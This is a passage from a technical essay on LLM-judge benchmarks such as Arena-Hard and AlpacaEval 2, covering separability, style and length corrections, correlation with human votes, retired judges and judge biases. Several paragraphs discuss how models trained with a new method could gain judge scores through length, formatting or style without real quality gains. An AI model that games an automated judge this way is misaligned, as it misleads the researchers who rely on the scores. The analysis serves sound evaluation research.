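In Arena-Hard version 0.1, the baseline is the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the default judge is the same GPT-4 Turbo preview that AlpacaEval 2 uses. The judge first writes its own solution to the prompt. It then compares the two answers and gives one of five verdicts: the first is much better, the first is better, they are about equal, the second is better, or the second is much better. Li and colleagues run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model.

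Arena-Hard then fits a Bradley-Terry model, as Chatbot Arena does. The fit adds very little here, because each tested model is compared only with the baseline. Without style control, the fitted win rate is the weighted share of verdicts that the tested model won, with a tie counted as half a win.

The weights matter more. In the benchmark's code, a "much better" verdict counts as three ordinary ones, so a model pays heavily for bad failures. Suppose that a model receives these 1,000 verdicts:

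| Verdict on the tested model | Number | Weight | Weighted wins | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 200 | 3 | 600 | 600 |
| Better | 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Equal | 200 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Worse | 150 | 1 | 0 | 150 |
| Much worse | 50 | 3 | 0 | 150 |

Its score is 1,100 out of 1,500, or 73.3%. With equal weights it would be 70%. If the five verdicts instead earned 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 points, the average would be 63.8%.

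Published figures differ in the same way. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a dataset of graded verdicts on 72 models, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o has a mean of 0.668. It scores 79.2% on the leaderboard in Li and colleagues' paper. The two numbers are not both win rates, and the 12-point gap between them is probably mostly due to how they were calculated.

### Separability

A benchmark can rank models in roughly the right order and still be too noisy to show which of two models is better. Li and colleagues therefore measure separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. They used 20 models (190 pairs) that appeared on both Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval in April 2024, and estimated the intervals by resampling each benchmark's results 100 times.

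| Benchmark | Separability | Pairs separated, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard 0.1 | 87.4% | 166 |
| Chatbot Arena, English votes | 85.8% | 163 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 83.2% | 158 |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 43 |

Arena-Hard separates nearly four times as many pairs of models as MT-Bench, but only eight more than AlpacaEval 2. Much of its separability comes from judging many answers rather than choosing hard prompts. When the judge saw each pair of answers in just one order, Arena-Hard's separability fell to 80.5%, while two sets of 500 randomly chosen Chatbot Arena prompts reached 74.7% and 76.3% under the same conditions.

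A benchmark can have high separability and still rank models in the wrong order. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer could separate most pairs with high confidence. Li and colleagues therefore also report agreement with human rankings.

The intervals are also probably too narrow. Li and colleagues resample comparisons, but each prompt supplies two comparisons of the same two answers, so the second adds less information than a comparison on a new prompt would. For models that score between 40% and 80%, their intervals are about ±2 to ±3 points, roughly what 1,000 independent comparisons would give. The expected interval from 500 prompts is ±4.4 points.

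Li and colleagues say that separability matters when comparing checkpoints from the same training run, which is close to what alignment papers do. But their 20 models range from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 70B, and most pairs differ widely in performance. Models with similar performance are harder to separate. On their larger leaderboard, the top five models score between 77.6% and 79.3%, and all five confidence intervals overlap.

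### How style control changes the result

Li and colleagues later added Chatbot Arena's style control to Arena-Hard. Unlike AlpacaEval 2's correction, this control counts 20 extra words as a bigger difference between short answers than between long ones.

They tested it by instructing three models to write in different styles:

| Model and instruction | Score without control | Score with control |
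|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no instruction | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, as much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, as much formatting as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, no instruction | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, as much detail as possible | 80.0 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no instruction | 23.1 | 33.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, as much detail as possible | 25.6 | 28.9 |

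Asking Llama for detail raised its score by 9 points without style control but lowered it by 2 points with style control. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game style-controlled scores by manipulating length or formatting. The results support that for the instructions tested, but a training run can try far more ways of writing than four prompts cover.

The regression adjustment may also overcorrect. Heavily formatted Llama answers scored almost the same as ordinary ones before the adjustment and nearly 7 points lower after it. The scores alone don't show whether the extra formatting hid a real decline in quality or the adjustment subtracted more than the formatting had added.

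Style control changed the scores even of models that received no instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 10 points when Li and colleagues applied it, although the answers and verdicts were the same. A paper that gives an Arena-Hard score without saying whether it used style control omits a choice that can change the score by more than most claimed improvements.

### How the judge and set-up change the result

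Changing the judge can have a similar effect. When Dubois and colleagues re-scored five models on AlpacaEval, Mistral Large had a win rate of 32.7% with the GPT-4 Turbo preview as judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself. All three judges put the five models in the same order, though the models were far apart in quality.

A model's score can change even when the judge and baseline stay the same. Llama 3.1 70B scores 55.7% on the leaderboard in Li and colleagues' paper but 44.5% in their style experiment, though its answers were about the same length in both, at just over 600 tokens. Differences in how the model was run, such as its system prompt, software or numerical precision, could be responsible. An 11-point gap between two runs of nominally the same model is a good reason to generate and judge all the answers in a comparison under the same conditions, instead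 of copying a competitor's score from another table.

### What version 2.0 changed

Arena-Hard 2.0 came out in spring 2025, and its verdicts are available in LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*. It has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, a category the original criteria had mostly excluded. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 serve as judges, and style control is now part of the standard method. Li and colleagues had earlier tested using judges from two developers, and found that combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro raised separability from 87.4% to 89.5%.

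| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 0.1 | Arena-Hard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805, relatively simple | 500, hard and mostly technical | 500 hard, 250 creative writing |
| Baseline model | GPT-4 Turbo preview, November 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo preview, November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo preview, November 2023 | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 |
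| Form of verdict | Probability, one random order | Five grades, both orders | Five grades, both orders |
| Bias correction | Length | Optional, for length and formatting | Length and formatting |
| Cost per model | $10 | $20 to $25 | Depends on the judge |

The $20 figure for version 0.1 is from Li and colleagues' paper, and the $25 figure is from LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which announced the benchmark.

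Scores from the two versions of Arena-Hard are not comparable, and the same model could score 30 points lower on version 2.0 than on version 0.1. A score of 50% on version 0.1 means that the judge found a model as good as a GPT-4 from early 2023. On version 2.0's hard prompts, it means as good as o3-mini, a much later model that reasons before it answers. Scores can't be converted between versions because the prompts, the judges and the treatment of style changed along with the baseline.

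The evidence for version 0.1 doesn't necessarily apply to version 2.0 either. *Arena-Hard v2*, a page on the leaderboard website LLM Stats, lists a 98.6% correlation with human rankings and three times the separation of MT-Bench for version 2.0, but Li and colleagues published those figures for version 0.1 in 2024.

### Scores near the ceiling and the floor

Strong models already score high on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard version 0.1, the top style-controlled score was 86.4% in November 2024, according to a copy of the project's page in Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*. For version 2.0, Wizwand, an aggregator whose figures call for caution, lists best results of 85.9% on hard prompts and 90.8% on creative writing. AlpacaEval 2 still uses its 2023 baseline, against which Meng and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter Gemma model had reached 72.4% by 2024. Today's leading models are much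 stronger than any of these baselines, so they probably have little room left to improve their scores on AlpacaEval 2 or either version of Arena-Hard.

When a model wins nearly every comparison, its score depends on a small number of losses. A rise in win rate from 50% to 55% corresponds to about 35 points on the Chatbot Arena scale, and a rise from 90% to 95% to about 130. Estimates of the model's strength also become less certain at high win rates. With 500 prompts and one win or loss on each, the 95% interval is about ±30 points at a win rate of 50% and ±70 at 95%. Some of the few losses will also be the judge's mistakes, especially if the judge is weaker than the model it is judging.

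Alignment researchers usually train small models, so the bottom of the scale often matters more to them than the top. One of Wizwand's lists for version 2.0, with nine results, has a best score of 7.03%. At that level a model wins about 35 of 500 prompts, and a method that adds one percentage point wins five more. Version 2.0 gives frontier models more room to improve, but it leaves less room to distinguish the weaker models on which researchers test new training methods.

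### What happens when a judge retires

The original judge, the GPT-4 Turbo preview, is no longer generally available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for both the preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It also lists the preview for shutdown on 23 October 2026, but this appears to be a duplicate entry, because a developer reported in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the model had been unavailable since March. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but this is unlikely to help most academic groups.

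Losing a baseline model does little harm, because new models' answers can still be compared with its stored answers. Losing the judge is worse, because researchers cannot get its verdict on new answers and so cannot add a new method to the same scale. They can still recalculate old scores from the stored verdicts, with or without style control.

Version 2.0 faces the same problem after less than two years. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. In September 2026, Google limited Gemini 2.5 to people who had used it before. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records that Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on 2 November and planned to route requests automatically to newer models from 1 December. Rerouting is riskier for research than a shutdown because a script that calls Gemini 2.5 would keep running and return another model's verdicts, and its user might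 never notice.

A new paper can still make a fair comparison by re-scoring every method with one available judge. This requires the competitors' trained models, or at least their answers, so it helped that Meng and colleagues had released theirs. The starting model's score rose by 23 points when Qu and colleagues re-scored it with GPT-4.1, so comparing a new method's GPT-4.1 score with DPO's old published score could show a large improvement even if the new method were no better than DPO.

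An open-weight judge would stay available longer, since anyone can keep a copy. Li and colleagues tried Llama 3 70B as a judge and found that it agreed less well with human rankings than the GPT-4 Turbo preview did and separated fewer model pairs (81.6% compared with 87.4%). Newer open models may do better, but each would have to be checked against human votes before its scores could stand in for people's preferences.

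## Correlation between automatic scores and human votes

The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard papers defend their judges by showing that the benchmarks rank models much as Chatbot Arena's voters do. Published correlations range from about 0.75 to 0.99, depending on who measured them, which models were included and which version of the Arena ranking was used. Even the highest correlations come from sets of models that differ from one another far more than two versions of one model usually do.

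### What the designers reported

Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2 with Chatbot Arena in early 2024, using the 38 models that both had ranked. The Spearman correlation was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the length-controlled one. With 38 models, a correlation of 0.94 means that a typical model is about four places away from its rank in the human vote, and 0.98 means about two places.

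The improvement is less certain than those figures suggest. When Dubois and colleagues resampled the data, the p-value for the difference was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also tried two simpler corrections. Dividing the win rate by a function of the difference in length gave a correlation of 0.96, and averaging separately over longer and shorter answers gave 0.95. They preferred the regression partly because it had the highest correlation, so 0.98 may be slightly too high.

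Li and colleagues reported "89.1% agreement" with human rankings for Arena-Hard in June 2024 and a "98.6% correlation" in the version they published in 2025. The two numbers measure different things, so the higher one does not by itself show progress.

Agreement is an average score over the pairs of models that Chatbot Arena separates with 95% confidence. A pair scores +1 if Arena-Hard separates it in the same order, -1 if it does so in the opposite order, and 0 if Arena-Hard's confidence intervals for the two models overlap. If Arena-Hard ordered 90 of 100 pairs correctly, reversed one and left nine undecided, its agreement would be 89%. A benchmark that reversed none but left 11 undecided would get the same figure. Agreement therefore rewards narrow confidence intervals as well as correct order, whereas a rank correlation ignores the intervals. So Arena-Hard's higher agreement doesn't show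 that its ranking is closer to the voters' ranking.

### What a re-measurement found in 2025

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 23 newer models, from Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, using Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking of 18 April 2025 as the reference. They also included two benchmarks that don't need a judge to compare open-ended answers. IFEval has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. MixEval uses multiple-choice and short-answer questions from older tests, matched to real users' queries.

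| Benchmark | Correlation with style-controlled votes | Same, after averaging ranks with IFEval | Correlation with votes without style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, lenient grading | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.893 |
| Arena-Hard, raw | 0.905 | 0.946 | 0.936 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.882 | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| MixEval | 0.816 | 0.900 | 0.727 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.761 | 0.891 | 0.839 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 | 0.815 |

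With a correlation of 0.746, a typical model is about five places out of position in a list of 23. Liu and colleagues found that every alignment benchmark they tested did worse than its designers had reported, and suggest that the stronger models in their list were harder to rank.

The length-controlled win rate correlated slightly less well with the votes than the raw win rate did, whichever Arena ranking served as the reference. Style control also lowered Arena-Hard's correlation, even with an Arena ranking that was adjusted for style. With 23 models, these differences are too small to show that the corrections do harm. But they don't support the claim that correcting for length or style reliably brings a benchmark closer to human votes.

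IFEval matched the voters' ranking about as well as Arena-Hard did, even though it uses a program to check things like word counts and doesn't measure whether an answer is helpful. With 23 models, the 95% interval around either correlation runs from roughly 0.8 to 0.96, so neither benchmark is clearly ahead. Capable models tend both to follow instructions precisely and to write answers that people like, so almost any test of general ability will correlate with votes across a wide range of models. A correlation of 0.9 therefore doesn't show that a benchmark measures preference.

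Liu and colleagues' AlignEval benchmark tests how well a model judges other models' answers, without evaluating any answers the model wrote itself. The scores from one version still had a correlation of 0.885 with human votes.

Averaging each model's rank on a benchmark with its IFEval rank raised every correlation in the table, presumably because the benchmarks have different errors that partly cancel. The correlation for AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled score rose the most, from 0.746 to 0.925, but IFEval alone had already reached 0.919, so AlpacaEval 2 added almost nothing. Arena-Hard added more, with a correlation of 0.946 when combined with IFEval.

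The choice of prompts explains some of the gap between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the prompts, the judge, the form of the verdict and the scoring formula separately. Arena-Hard's prompts always gave a higher correlation with Chatbot Arena than AlpacaEval's did, but its five-grade verdicts almost always did worse than a plain choice between two answers. With plain choices on Arena-Hard's prompts, the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B reached a correlation of 0.93 as judge, comparable to AlpacaEval 2's standard set-up. An open judge is therefore more practical than the earlier result for Llama 3 70B suggested, at least for ranking a wide range of models.

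### Why the correlation falls among similar models

The correlation between a benchmark's scores and human votes depends on which models are compared as well as on the benchmark. If the models are all of similar strength, the same errors produce a lower correlation, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

The table below splits the 23 models in Liu and colleagues' published scores into the 12 that voters ranked highest (Arena ranks 10 to 58) and the other 11 (ranks 65 to 119). The figures for the two groups are new calculations from those scores, not results they reported.

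| Benchmark | All 23 models, published | Top 12, calculated | Bottom 11, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, raw | 0.905 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.882 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| IFEval | 0.919 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.34 | 0.71 |

Among the top 12 models, the squared differences between AlpacaEval 2 rank and vote rank add up to 188.5, which gives a rank correlation of about $1 - 6 \times 188.5 / (12 \times 143) = 0.34$. The largest difference is for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which has the highest length-controlled win rate of the 12 but ranks ninth among them by votes. Llama 3.1 405B ranks fifth by votes and tenth on AlpacaEval 2. Its length-controlled win rate is 39.2%, below the 44.9% of Gemma 2 9B, which ranks 52 places lower by votes.

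With only 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.34 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.3 to 0.8, so we can't tell from these figures which benchmark is best among strong models. The bottom group shows that halving a list doesn't always ruin the correlation, though its models still differ widely, with raw Arena-Hard scores from 16% to 70%. Among the top 12, all four measures fall sharply, including the two with excellent correlations over the whole list.

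A simple model shows why this happens. Suppose that a benchmark score is a model's true strength, as voters would measure it, plus an error. If the strengths have standard deviation $s$ and the errors have standard deviation $e$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

If models' strengths have a standard deviation of 80 points on the Arena scale and benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.95 with those strengths, the benchmark's errors have a standard deviation of about 26 points. If the errors stay the same size but we include only models whose strengths have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation drops to 0.69.

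The same assumptions give the chance that the benchmark puts two models in the right order, if the errors are normally distributed and independent:

| True gap in Arena points | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| 10 | 61% |
| 25 | 75% |
| 50 | 91% |
| 100 | 99.6% |

A benchmark with a correlation of 0.95 could therefore rank two models 10 points apart correctly only slightly more than half the time. It may do better than the table implies when comparing two versions of one model, because the errors for the two versions aren't independent. The versions share much of their style, so some of the judge's bias for or against that style cancels. But if training with the new method gives one version a habit that helps it more with the judge than with people, the errors favour the new method.

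Liu and colleagues' list includes three pairs of successive Llama models of the same size. These pairs are their data's closest match to the comparison in an alignment paper, although Meta may have changed more than the preference training between versions. Lower Arena ranks are better.

| Older and newer model | Arena rank | Arena-Hard, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
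| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 96, 103 | 21.3, 28.7 | 20.0, 24.4 | 77.1, 79.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B | 65, 56 | 51.9, 56.7 | 38.1, 35.6 | 84.1, 87.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | 56, 37 | 56.7, 62.9 | 35.6, 38.6 | 87.9, 92.2 |

Arena-Hard and IFEval each ordered two of the three pairs as voters did, while AlpacaEval 2 ordered only one that way. Three pairs are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the votes may not clearly separate the two 8B models. Still, Arena-Hard gave the newer 8B model a 7-point lead even though voters had ranked it lower, despite a high correlation over the full list.

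Gao and colleagues studied close pairs more systematically. For a chosen limit $u$, they kept only pairs of models whose Arena scores differ by at most $u$ points. They then counted the pairs that the benchmark orders as voters do, $C_u$, and those that it reverses, $D_u$. If there are no ties, their measure is

$$\tau_u = \frac{C_u - D_u}{C_u + D_u}$$

This is Kendall's tau, another measure of how well two rankings agree, restricted to close pairs. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if half are. Gao and colleagues also dropped every pair whose Arena confidence intervals overlapped, to avoid penalizing a benchmark for failing to separate models that voters hadn't separated either.

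They found that performance "declines sharply" when the models are similar, and they name comparing checkpoints fine-tuned from one pretrained model as an important case. A paper that cites AlpacaEval 2's 0.98 correlation to support a small lead over DPO is therefore relying on a figure from the much easier task of ranking less similar models.

### Agreement on individual answers

A rank correlation can also hide how often a judge and a voter disagree about the same two answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also warned that a judge that grades one answer at a time may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that its grades may shift if the judge model changes.

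Recent measurements are much lower. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models rejudge 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine models. They excluded battles that voters had called a tie or "both are bad". Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and Han and Kim counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer both times.

They measured agreement on single battles with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They also fitted Bradley-Terry rankings to each judge's verdicts and to the votes on the same battles. Nine models form 36 pairs, so a random ranking would order about 18 of them the same way as the voters' ranking.

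| Judge | Kappa with votes | Kendall's tau between rankings | Pairs in the voters' order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 21 |

When they picked a winner, the best judge matched the human vote about 70% of the time, the median judge about 64%, and GPT-6 Luna about 54%. These are rough estimates calculated from the judges' kappas and tie rates.

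Individual verdicts can be this unreliable and still produce a good ranking, because random mistakes average out over many battles. This happened with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not with the other three. The median tau was 0.667, although Han and Kim had predicted before seeing the results that it would exceed 0.8. They also cite JuStRank, in which Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 48 judge set-ups and found that a judge can be good at assessing single answers but bad at ranking models, or the reverse. Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

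The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did, so researchers can't assume that a newer or stronger judge will bring their scores closer to human preference. Lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean worse verdicts, since a more capable judge may notice errors that voters miss.

Repeating an evaluation with a second judge offers limited protection against errors. Human votes showed a statistically significant winner for 23 pairs of models. Flash-Lite and Haiku, which come from different companies, each picked that winner for 22 pairs, but they got the same pair wrong, so checking whether they agreed added nothing. Requiring a second judge to agree with GPT-6 Luna filtered out most of Luna's mistakes, but left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs. A researcher without human votes couldn't tell which of these situations applied.

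Judges also tend to disagree with the voter on the same battles. In 15.8% of the battles on which Flash-Lite, Haiku and Luna all picked a winner, all three chose the answer that the voter had rejected. The figure would have been 3.5% if their disagreements with the voter had been independent. Han and Kim describe an analysis by Arena in which twelve judges saw 1,460 battles from 2026. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

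This overlap could come from a bias that all the judges share or from noisy human votes. Each battle has only one vote, so if that voter was careless or had unusual taste, every competent judge would disagree with the vote. Han and Kim can't separate the two explanations with their data. They note that the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about which model in a pair was better. The quirks of single voters average out in that comparison, so the result is consistent with noisy votes causing a substantial part of the overlap.

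The study is small, and it tested judges on Arena battles rather than on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard. Han and Kim also disclose that they dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results. They note that nine models are too few to tell from a ranking whether a judge's disagreements with voters are random or systematic. The same caution applies to larger correlations based on a few dozen models.

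### Why more verdicts do not remove bias

Collecting more verdicts from a language model judge reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose model A truly beats the baseline on 50 of 100 prompts and model B on 52, and the judge is right on 90 prompts for each model. For A, the judge counts eight losses as wins and two wins as losses. For B, it makes five mistakes in each direction. A then scores 56 and B scores 52, so the judge reverses their order despite being 90% accurate. With ten times as many prompts and the same error rates, the order would still be wrong but would look more certain.

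Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles for each pair of models and checked how many a judge needed to pick the voters' winner at least 95% of the time. Flash-Lite and Haiku needed 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs tested, whereas human votes needed 50 or more on eight of those pairs. A well-aligned judge is thus less noisy than individual voters. But Sonnet failed to reach the voters' conclusion at any sample size tested on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16.

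One remedy is to collect human votes on a small share of the prompts, measure the judge's average error there, and subtract that error from the judge's score on all the prompts. The benefit depends on the correlation $r$ between the judge's verdicts and people's votes on the same answers. If judge verdicts are free and the correction is as efficient as possible, the number of human votes needed falls from $n$ to

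$$n(1 - r^2)$$

Halving the number of votes requires a correlation of about 0.71. The rough calculation above gives a correlation of about 0.26 for Han and Kim's median judge, which would save about 7% of the votes, and 0.38 for the best one, which would save about 14%.

According to Han and Kim's summary, *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner et al., 2025) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, correcting its bias can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The paper also shows that bias can distort rankings even when the judge is highly accurate, as in the example of models A and B.

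The limit on savings matters most for leading models, which are now stronger than the 2023 judge that AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard 0.1 share. It applies less directly to most alignment papers, because the small models they test are usually weaker than the judge, but the warning about bias applies fully to those papers. A small difference in how the judge errs on two models can produce a lead of two or three points, and a training method that changes a model's style may well cause such a difference.

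### A judge trained on votes

In July 2026, Arena launched AutoEval, which replaces the general-purpose judge with a reward model trained on millions of Arena users' votes. To score a new model, AutoEval takes real prompts and answers from the site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers to each prompt, and AutoEval converts the difference into a probability that a voter would prefer the new model's answer. It enters these probabilities as partial votes in the usual Arena calculation, alongside real votes on the other models.

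Arena reports that its reward model predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It says that as models improve, obvious failures become rarer and often neither answer is better in every respect. General-purpose judges do poorly on such cases, while a model trained on votes can learn which qualities voters tend to prefer.

To test the whole system, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored the models released after that date. The rank correlation with the scores from live votes was above 0.98. For pairs among more than 40 test models, the results depended on the gap in their live scores:

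| Gap in live Arena scores | AutoEval's accuracy in picking the better model |
|---|---|
| More than 15 points | 100% |
| More than 10 points | Over 90% |
| Less than 5 points | No meaningful test, because live votes can't separate the models either |

These are by far the best published results for close pairs, and reporting accuracy by the size of the gap is much more informative than reporting a single correlation. But Arena was testing its own product, AutoEval, and published the results in an announcement promoting it. Any flaws in the votes carry over to AutoEval. Arena acknowledges that people's preferences change over time, so the reward model needs regular retraining.

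If AutoEval is as accurate as Arena reports, it could settle some of the comparisons in alignment papers. For the instruct version of Llama 3 8B, SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (44.7% to 40.3%) would correspond to about 31 Arena points if voters agreed with the judge. Its lead on Arena-Hard (33.8% to 32.6%) would correspond to about 9, just below the range for which Arena claims more than 90% accuracy. But the accuracy test used models released before AutoEval was public, so their developers couldn't have trained them to score well on it. Researchers would need new human votes to find out whether AutoEval is as accurate for models that were.

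## Controlled experiments on the biases of LLM judges

A judge's correlation with human votes shows how well it ranks models, but controlled experiments can help explain why it goes wrong. Researchers change one feature of an answer, such as its position, length or layout, keep the rest the same, and check whether the verdict changes.

A bias that looks alarming in such an experiment may do no harm in an alignment paper, where what matters is the gap between two methods. Suppose that a judge's score for method $m$ is the true quality of its answers, $Q_m$, plus a bias of strength $b$ towards some feature that the answers have in amount $f_m$. The gap between methods 1 and 2 is then

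$$S_1 - S_2 = (Q_1 - Q_2) + b\,(f_1 - f_2)$$

A judge's bias toward a feature, however strong, doesn't change the gap between two methods if both produce the feature equally. For example, if a judge adds 2 points for every 10% of extra length, two methods whose answers are both 30% longer than the baseline's each gain 6 points, and the gap between them stays correct. If one method's answers are 50% longer, it gains another 4 points without any improvement in quality.

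### Answer order

In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, who created MT-Bench, tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and showed each pair of answers to each judge in both orders. The test was deliberately hard, since two answers from the same model rarely differ much. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, on 24%. When Claude v1 contradicted itself, it almost always chose whichever answer came first. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%.

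Liu and colleagues later tested GPT-4o with the benchmarks' own prompts. They paired answers from 15 models with answers from each benchmark's usual baseline model and asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was better, once in each order. Its two verdicts conflicted in 58.3% of the AlpacaEval comparisons and 50.7% of the Arena-Hard ones.

A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would contradict itself half the time when the two answers swapped positions. More generally, if a judge picks a given answer with probability $a$ in either position, its two verdicts differ with probability $2a(1-a)$, which is at most one half. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 58.3% of about 12,000 AlpacaEval pairs. Indecision alone can't explain that rate, so GPT-4o must also have favoured one position on many of the pairs.

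These error rates apply to Liu and colleagues' setup, not to the benchmarks. They asked in a short prompt for the better answer without any explanation, whereas Arena-Hard's judge first writes its own solution and can call a tie. The standard judge is also a different model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the contradictory verdicts came from pairs too similar to separate and from cases in which GPT-4o was effectively guessing.

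The usual correction is to judge every pair in both orders and treat a contradiction as a tie. This stops position from favouring either model, but a contradictory pair then contributes nothing to the comparison. Let $c$ be the share of pairs with consistent verdicts and $w$ the share of those that the tested model wins. Its score is

$$c\,w + \frac{1-c}{2}$$

With $c = 0.417$, as in the AlpacaEval experiment, two methods that win 60% and 50% of the consistent pairs score 54.2% and 50%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 4.2.

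If a benchmark judges each pair only once, in a random order, position bias still favours neither model on average, but it adds noise. The table shows roughly how many prompts a perfectly consistent judge would need for the same precision, assuming scores near 50% and GPT-4o's rates of contradiction.

| | AlpacaEval prompts | Arena-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 805 | 500 |
| Equivalent number, both orders | 336 | 247 |
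| Equivalent number, one random order | 140 | 122 |

AlpacaEval 2 shows the judge each pair of responses in only one order, chosen at random. This is less of a problem than the table implies because the benchmark records the judge's probability of preferring a response instead of a win or loss, so a nearly undecided judge moves the score only slightly.

Researchers combine the verdicts from the two orders in different ways. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as the winner if the judge picks it in one order and calls a tie in the other, whereas Han and Kim require the judge to pick it in both. The stricter rule produces more ties, so a paper should apply one rule to every method it compares. If it does, order is the least worrying of the four biases, because a training method can't affect where its answers appear.

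### Length

A training method can control the length of a model's answers, and longer answers often contain more information. To separate length from content, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, but GPT-4 did so in only two.

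GPT-4's result suggests that a good judge responds more to what the words add than to how many there are. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2025) develops this idea by splitting the win rate into two components, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic content. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. The paper's controlled experiments indicated that length affects the verdict by changing information mass.

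If that is right, setting the effect of length to zero removes some deserved credit for useful information along with the bias.

Hu and colleagues' correction, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a baseline answer in the same range of lengths. The judge therefore compares two real answers, whereas AlpacaEval 2's length-control regression has to predict what the judge would have preferred at equal length. Matching lengths also penalises padding, since a padded answer may be compared with a more useful one of similar length. But it can't show that a reader would have preferred 100 words to 600, because it doesn't compare answers of such different lengths.

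A length correction also has to suit the judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares four judge models and finds a length bias in all but Skywork. The paper warns that a judge's accuracy or its correlation with human preferences can hide such differences. Two judges might match human votes equally well overall even if only one rewards length. Researchers who replace AlpacaEval 2's retired judge would therefore need to refit the length correction to the new judge's verdicts.

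Length bias cancels out only if the methods being compared write answers of similar length. Preference training can easily make the lengths differ. If the preferred answers in the training data tend to be longer, a method that learns more from the preference pairs may also learn to write longer answers. Listing average length beside each win rate in a table lets readers see when this might have happened.

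### Style and substance

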